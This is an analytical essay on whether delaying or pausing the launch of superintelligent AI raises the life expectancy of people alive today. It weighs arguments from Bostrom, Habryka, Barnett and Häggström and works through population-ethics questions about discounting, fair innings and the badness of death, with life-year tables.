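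In this scenario, the best pause is 1.3 years whether the risk starts at 20% or at 50%. The calculation also gives less weight to distant years and to years added to an already long life.

We repeated the calculation with the survivor curve and without those extra weights. For a starting risk of 20%, the best pause is still 1.3 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 10%, and after that the risk falls too slowly to justify the deaths during a longer pause. For a starting risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 years.

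Bostrom advises moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before launching it fully. The case for that pause doesn't depend entirely on the high death rate he assumes, but it does depend on the burst of safety progress, which is a guess.

He also warns that a badly run pause could do harm, and he does not claim that his models justify any particular policy.

### One percentage point a year

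Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argues that, as a rule of thumb, someone who cares only about people alive today should slow AI down only if each year of delay cuts the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point. Habryka also cares about future people and doesn't accept the rule himself.

The rule is roughly right, though a little strict for the next few years. If the risk is 20%, the condition for the best launch date implies that another year of waiting is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about half a percentage point. This threshold is lower than the 0.7% yearly death rate mainly because a fifth of launches would have killed the people who die during that year anyway. The threshold rises as the present population ages, and would reach one percentage point in about 15 years if the risk were then 10%. With Bostrom's death rate, it would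 be nearly two points today.

Habryka also argues that if AGI were still more than 50 years away, most people alive today would die before it arrived, so they should rush towards it if the risk were below 50%. He relied on the ChatGPT table that overstates later deaths, but his conclusion holds up. On the survivor curve, 42% of people alive today would still be living in 50 years. If waiting that long removed the risk completely, an immediate launch would still give the present population more years of life if its risk were below about 55%.

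He objects that following the rule consistently would probably destroy humanity within a century. Taking a 1% risk of extinction every year for 100 years gives a 63% chance of extinction.

Another participant in the debate replied that the risk need not recur every year, because once people have safely built superintelligence, they are unlikely to face another choice between human survival and much longer lives. This reply is convincing if the danger comes from a single launch, as in Bostrom's model.

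The same participant argued that a well-used delay would easily meet that threshold. He thought it would make sense, even for someone who counts only living people, to spend about ten years using AI systems no more capable than top human experts before building anything far more capable. People could control these systems and use them for safety research and to reduce deaths from ordinary causes. He thought it very unlikely, perhaps a 7% chance, that the world would make as much effort to reduce the risk as even the one-point rule would justify.

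In a related exchange, a participant estimated that a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. If the risk is 20%, that would reduce it by two percentage points a year, four times the threshold we calculated. We find that such a pause would raise the life expectancy of people alive today if the starting risk were above about 7%. But nobody has measured how much safer a year of research makes AI, so the estimate of a half is only an opinion.

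People who care about more than their own lifespan would often accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. One participant in that exchange would give up a year of AI progress to avoid a 0.1% risk, and another thought societies would choose a threshold closer to 0.01%.

### Barnett's case against delay

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that delaying AI would do serious harm to people alive today. He reasons that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would almost certainly be powerful enough to transform medicine. If it arrives decades later than it could have, many people who might have lived much longer will die of cancer, dementia or old age. He concludes that people who put the risk of extinction below about 15% have good personal reasons to want faster progress. He agrees that people who think AI is very likely to kill everyone should prefer to wait.

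In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, Barnett accepts that his case depends largely on the risk being low. Elsewhere he also assumes that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk only slightly.

The second assumption matters more. Based on the survivor curve, if the risk is 15%, launching now is better for people alive today only if waiting another year would cut the risk by less than about half a percentage point. If the risk fell by a tenth each year, they would gain most from waiting between six and seven years. Barnett is right that they lose something by waiting, but a low risk alone isn't enough to conclude that they lose more than they gain.

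One commenter objected to calling the lost medical progress a harm, arguing that a factory harms someone by giving them cancer, while a scientist who retires before finding a cure only fails to help. Barnett answered that regulation is more like forcing a surgeon to stop an operation that would have saved the patient. The distinction affects who is to blame, but not how many life-years are lost.

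### Preferences and consent

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizes Bostrom's paper for ignoring what people want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would reject the question as absurd rather than answer 20% or even 1%. Many also care about what happens after they die, including to people who don't exist yet.

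Bostrom considers the wish to protect one's children and grandchildren, which favours waiting. He thinks the wish to save parents and grandparents, which favours speed, roughly cancels it out. Häggström replies that this reasoning still covers only people alive today.

He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which he thinks goes too far, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

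Bostrom answered similar objections in the discussion of his paper. He studies counting only existing people as one part of a more complicated moral view, and doesn't claim that it is the correct view. He also points out that a patient may want to know the odds of an operation and still make the final decision. Similarly, estimating what people would gain from a launch doesn't settle who should decide on it.

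This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't refute Häggström's main point. A higher average life expectancy doesn't give a government or company permission to take the risk on everyone's behalf. Häggström's prediction about public opinion is also untested, and people might answer differently if they believed the longer life was really available.

### Long lives without superintelligence

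Several commenters object that superintelligence may not be the only way to live much longer. Ordinary medical research might slow ageing, perhaps with help from less powerful AI. Others mention cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. If any of these worked, people would lose fewer years of life by waiting for superintelligence.

Bostrom agrees that a medical breakthrough could considerably change the best date for advanced AI. He argues that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years does now.

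He also models a fall in the death rate to 1/1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available. If AGI is ready now and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if he gives distant years more weight. In the simpler formula, which treats all years alike, people would have no reason to launch until the risk had disappeared, because they could already expect to live 1,400 years without launching.

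One commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. His main results therefore assume that it won't happen. Bostrom replied that longevity research had made slow progress so far and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, and saw this as another reason to place any pause as late as possible.

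Only a large breakthrough would change the answer much. If death rates keep falling by 0.85% a year, roughly their recent pace, the best wait in the 20% example is about half a year longer. The commenter is right that a radical improvement should be assigned a probability, but nobody in the discussion offered one.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

One commenter bases a different objection on a footnote where Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% very long lives. Most people would find that plan monstrous. The commenter thinks the gamble with everyone's lives is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because under the plan the survivors could rebuild.

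Bostrom replied that the 97% limit shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He also sees a moral difference between killing people chosen by lottery and allowing a risky technology to develop. A lottery leaves some people dead and others with 1,400 years of life, and some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

The commenter answered that the problem isn't limited to the simplest model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's timing formula is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. With the survivor curve, the best time is after about 18 years, when the risk is 19%. Even with the correct death rates, maximizing the life expectancy of people alive today can mean accepting almost a one-in-five chance of killing them all.

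## Which people and which years should count?

If a catastrophe is due in forty years, postponing it by ten years gains 41 billion life-years for people alive today, but about 95 billion for everyone who would be alive when it was due. The value of a delay also depends on how much weight different years get. Postponing a catastrophe due now by ten years is worth 22% as much as preventing it if all years count equally, 38% if later years count for less, and about 10% if what matters is living to seventy.

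### People born before the catastrophe

Lewis distinguishes person-affecting views that count only people who exist now from views that count everyone who will exist whatever we do. His example is a bomb set to go off in a thousand years. Planting it harms nobody if only people alive today count, because they will all be dead by then, but it harms the people it kills if everyone who will exist anyway counts.

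A child born in 2040 will exist whether or not anyone postpones a catastrophe due in 2046, so the wider view counts her. The table adds such children to the present population. We interpolated the future totals from the UN's projections and applied current death rates to the ten years of delay.

| Years until the catastrophe | People alive today who are still living (billions) | Everyone living (billions) | Ten-year delay, people alive today (billions of life-years) | Ten-year delay, everyone living (billions of life-years) |
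|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 8.9 | 72 | 85 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 63 | 90 |
| 30 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 52 | 93 |
| 40 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 41 | 95 |

On the wider count, the gain from a delay rises slowly as the date of the catastrophe gets later. The gain from prevention also rises, from 365 billion life-years to a little over 400 billion, so a ten-year delay is worth 22 or 23% of prevention at every date in the table. That share climbed to 41% for people alive today, but it stays nearly constant here because new births keep the wider group fairly young.

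On the wider view, total remaining life-years rise between now and 2066, although Lewis expected the ageing of the world's population to make later protection somewhat less valuable. Average remaining life falls from 44 years to about 40, but the population grows by more than a fifth.

"Everyone who will exist anyway" is hard to define because a treaty that halts AI development would change who is born. It would change people's jobs, moves and marriages, and so when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. Read strictly, the phrase excludes almost everyone born more than a short time after the treaty starts, and the wider count shrinks towards the present population. To keep the figures in the last column, we have to treat the children born before the original date as one group, regardless of which children they are.

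### People who exist only because of the delay

Children born during the delay, who would otherwise never have existed, raise a different problem. If a catastrophe due now comes ten years late, about 1.3 billion of them will be alive when it happens, judging by the number of children under ten today. The catastrophe would kill about 8.9 billion people instead of 8.3 billion, so the delay increases the death toll.

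If we count each of those children's deaths as the loss of a full life, the delay would seem to do more harm than good. Children under ten have about 91 billion life-years ahead of them at ordinary death rates, more than the 80 billion that the delay gains for people alive today.

That calculation compares today's adults with what would happen to them if the catastrophe came now, but compares the children with what would happen to them if it never came. The children would not have long lives on either date. They would live for about five years on average if the catastrophe were postponed, and would never exist if it came now.

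The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, distinguishes between independent and dependent interests. If someone sets a time bomb that injures a child a hundred years later, the child's interest in avoiding injury is *independent*, because the child would have had it whether or not anyone set the bomb. An interest is *dependent* if it exists only because of the act in question. A child born during the delay has an interest in surviving only because of the delay, so that interest is dependent. Dependent interests can still matter, as most people would agree if the child were certain to suffer terribly. But a short, happy childhood doesn't involve such suffering, so the child's early death is a weak reason against the delay.

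In an earlier paper, *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan argues that if a miserable existence can be bad for the person brought into it, a worthwhile existence can be good for that person. He thinks it would be arbitrary to accept one claim and reject the other. Someone who agrees could add the about 6.5 billion years these children live before the new date, which raises the gain from the delay by 8%. Someone who thinks that creating people adds no value should leave the children out on both sides and keep the original figure.

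### Lives or life-years

The benefit of preventing the catastrophe is easy to express in lives saved, which would be 8.3 billion if it were due now. It is unclear what "lives saved" would mean for a delay, because a delay never stops anyone from dying.

Counting lives saved gives a delay of one day and a delay of fifty years the same value, zero, because everyone who would have died in the catastrophe still dies, either in it or before it.

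One could also count the people who escape the catastrophe because they die of something else during the delay. For a ten-year delay starting now, that is nearly 700 million people. They are mostly old and receive only about 4% of the life-years gained. This method counts a man of 85 who dies of a stroke next spring as saved, but not a girl of ten who lives to twenty and is then killed by the catastrophe. A pandemic during the delay would increase the number of people counted as saved.

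A better method is to divide the life-years gained by the average remaining life of people alive today. Eighty billion life-years divided by 44 years is 1.8 billion lives. This measure grows with the delay and reaches 8.3 billion if the catastrophe is prevented entirely. But the result depends on the divisor, and dividing by life expectancy at birth, 73.8 years, gives only 1.1 billion. Adding up the fraction of their remaining life that each person gains gives about 2.3 billion, which is higher because old people gain nearly all the time they had left.

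The last two methods answer different questions, and neither number is wrong. But anyone who reports a delay as lives saved must also say how many life-years they count as one life, so it is simpler to report life-years.

### Discounting later years

Bostrom's middle case discounts future years of life by 3% a year. This is a pure time preference, meaning that people care less about what happens later simply because it is later. His model and ours both account separately for the chance that they will have died by then.

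At this rate, a year of life ten years from now counts 74% as much as a year of life today, and one forty years from now counts 30% as much. We applied the rate to the survivor curve for people alive today.

| Years until the catastrophe | Ten-year delay, discounted (billions) | Prevention, discounted (billions) | Delay as share of prevention | Share without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 184 | 38% | 22% |
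| 20 | 30 | 68 | 44% | 29% |
| 40 | 11 | 20 | 53% | 41% |

Discounting future years raises the value of delay relative to prevention, because most of the extra years from prevention come later. If a catastrophe would otherwise happen now, delaying it by about 14 years is worth half as much as preventing it, compared with 25 years when all years count equally.

Discounting also makes the date of the catastrophe much more important. Moving that date from 2030 to 2050 reduces the value of a one-year delay by about a fifth without discounting, and by more than half at a 3% discount rate.

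People disagree about whether to discount later years at all. A person may prefer a good year now to a good year at 60, but that doesn't make the later year worse when it comes. The case for discounting is stronger if the aim is to describe what people would choose for themselves than if it is to measure how much life they get.

### Should some years count for more?

Other weightings change the comparison in both directions. For the table, we assume that the catastrophe would otherwise happen now and is postponed by ten years. The figures are approximate, and we chose the double weights only to show whether the share rises or falls.

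| What counts | Delay as share of prevention |
|---|---|
| Every year equally | 22% |
| Extra years count for less, measured from today | 33% |
| Extra years count for less, measured from birth | 24% |
| Only years before age 70 | 26% |
| Only whether people reach 70 | 10% |
| Double weight for people under 20 | 20% |
| Double weight for people aged 60 and over | 24% |

If a ten-year delay is worth 22% as much as preventing the catastrophe completely, then a guaranteed ten-year delay is as good as a 22% chance of complete prevention.

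**Diminishing value.** Most people would probably prefer the certain ten years to that gamble. Bostrom makes a similar point, that few people would accept a coin toss that doubles their remaining time on heads and kills them at once on tails. He models this caution with a standard formula in which the value of a stretch of life rises more slowly than its length, and takes the strength of the effect (0.26) from studies in health economics. In our version, the value is the length raised to the power 0.74, so doubling the length multiplies the value by only 1.67.

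This raises the relative value of delay, but how much depends on whether we count years from today or from birth. If we count from today, the ten years of the delay come first and are worth the most. If we count from birth, a 40-year-old has already had 40 years, and each of the next ten is worth only slightly more than each of the thirty after them.

**A full life at seventy.** Some people think that dying before about seventy is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. If years after seventy are worth nothing, prevention loses about a quarter of its value and a ten-year delay loses less than a tenth, so the delay is worth more relative to prevention. The effect is larger when the catastrophe is due later. At forty years away, the delay's value rises from 41% to about 57% of prevention's.

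Bostrom rejects the view. He suspects that people who hold it are thinking of the illness, loneliness and lost abilities that often come with old age, not of age itself. He also cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People answering on their behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live.

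We can't use his argument that advanced AI could restore youthful health here, because our basic calculation assumes that people age normally. But the patients in the study were old and ill and still valued their time highly, which is a good reason to keep counting years after seventy.

The "fair innings" view sounds similar to the full cup view but is about fairness between people. Bostrom associates it with John Harris's *The Value of Life* (1985) and a 1997 article by the health economist Alan Williams. On this view, people who die young miss a share of life that others received, so the young have a stronger claim to medical resources than people who have had a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be longer, whereas on the full cup view seventy years would still be enough.

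A strict version of the fair innings view would count only how many people reach seventy. By that standard, a ten-year delay is worth much less than prevention, because it lets about 600 million people now in their sixties reach seventy, while prevention lets about six billion people do so. A child would gain ten years from the delay but still die before seventy. A less strict version would give extra weight to young people's years, which would also lower the value of delay relative to prevention, but only slightly.

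**Priority to the worse off.** Prioritarians think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. To apply this to lifespans, we need to decide who is worse off: the person with fewer years left, the person who has lived fewer years so far, or the person whose whole life will be shorter.

Bostrom argues against setting priorities by years lived so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill each of them at 30, and one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just because he has lived less. Comparing whole lives avoids this result, because both would die at 30 without the drug. Bostrom thinks this comparison gives somewhat more weight to older people in rich countries, since children there can expect decades of medical progress and people around 80 have the shortest expected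 lifespans.

But he is comparing lifespans in a world without superintelligence, where nobody dies in a catastrophe. If everyone is about to die, a 10-year-old has lived fewer years than an 80-year-old and will have a shorter total lifespan, and neither has any years left. Priority to the worse off then favours the young, which again lowers the relative value of delay.

### Living under a known threat

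So far, a year of life before a postponed catastrophe has counted as much as any other. That year could be worse if people knew the catastrophe was coming.

The legal scholar Matthew Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, asks whether a risk of death makes a life worse even if the person survives. He discusses Claire Finkelstein's example of passengers who learn only after landing that an engine failed during their flight. Finkelstein thinks they were harmed. Adler doubts that the statistical risk made their lives worse, partly because its size depends on which other flights we compare theirs with. He accepts that fear can make a life worse, and so can the disrespect of someone who knowingly endangers others.

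On his view, the years before the catastrophe are ordinary if nobody knows it is coming. Suppose instead that everyone knows, and dread makes each year 10% less valuable. Delaying a catastrophe due now by ten years is then worth 72 billion life-years instead of 80 billion, or 20% of the value of preventing it.

Preventing a later catastrophe also ends the dread early. If the catastrophe is due in twenty years, removing the threat today improves those twenty years as well as adding the years after them. The gain from delay therefore falls from 29% to 25% of the gain from prevention. The 10% figure is only an illustration, and we know of no measurement of how people would feel under such a threat.

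The threat could also spoil plans that take longer than the delay. McMahan thinks death is bad mainly because of the life it takes away, but also because it can reduce the meaning of the life before it. A ten-year delay gives a student time to finish a degree but not to have a career. Adler points out that a longer life can be worse than a shorter one if the added years are bad enough. Living under a threat for ten years would not be that bad for most people, but a delay maintained by war or severe repression could be worth much less than one would estimate from life tables.

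### What makes death bad?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for the person who dies, because that person no longer exists once it happens. If he is right, it might seem that people alive today have nothing to gain from a delay.

McMahan thinks Epicurus is wrong, because people object to death precisely on the grounds that they won't exist when they could have been enjoying life. He adds that even if Epicurus is right, continuing to live can be good for a person. Our calculation relies only on this weaker claim, since it adds up the years people live.

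The usual alternative to Epicurus's view is the deprivation account, which says that death is bad because it takes away good life a person would otherwise have had. How much it takes away depends on what would have happened instead. Adler discusses a young man of 20 killed by a bus, whose autopsy reveals a swollen blood vessel in his brain that would have killed him within a week. The accident took decades from him if the comparison is with a long life, but only a few days if it is with what would have happened without the accident.

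A postponed catastrophe is like the blood vessel because it may still kill the people who survive today. People who die today lose the delay gain if the later catastrophe is certain, and the prevention gain if it never comes. Adler avoids the question of how bad a death is by comparing complete lives in each possible outcome.

Counting every lost year equally has the awkward result that a newborn's death is the worst, because she has the most years left. McMahan finds it hard to believe that a fetus a few weeks before birth loses more by dying than a teenager does. On his *time-relative interest account*, the harm of death depends on how much good life a person loses and how strongly that person is connected to their later self through memory, character, beliefs and intentions. A newborn has almost no such connection to the adult she would become, so her interest in that adult life is weak.

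If we halve the weight of all gains to children under ten, the value of a ten-year delay of a catastrophe due now rises from 22% to 23% of the value of prevention. The increase is larger if we also account for how adults change over the decades. A woman of 25 may have a weaker connection to herself at 75 than at 30, so the years that only prevention would give her count for less. This works much like discounting, but the reason is psychological change rather than the passing of time.

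The philosopher John Broome objects that, on this account, people have conflicting reasons at different ages. A woman might have good reason at 30 to ensure she receives a painful treatment at 90, and good reason at 90 to refuse it. McMahan accepts that such conflicts occur but denies that they are irrational. He cites Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to lose his ideals and so signs away the land he will inherit. *The Badness of Death* (2024) also defends the account against three proposed counterexamples.

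A delay raises the same kind of conflict. Today's babies have only a weak interest now in their lives after 2046, but by then they will be about 20 and will have a strong interest in staying alive, whether or not anyone acts now. In McMahan's terms, that later interest is independent, like that of the child whom the time bomb injures. His account therefore gives babies less weight than young adults if the catastrophe is due now, but the same weight if it is due in twenty years.
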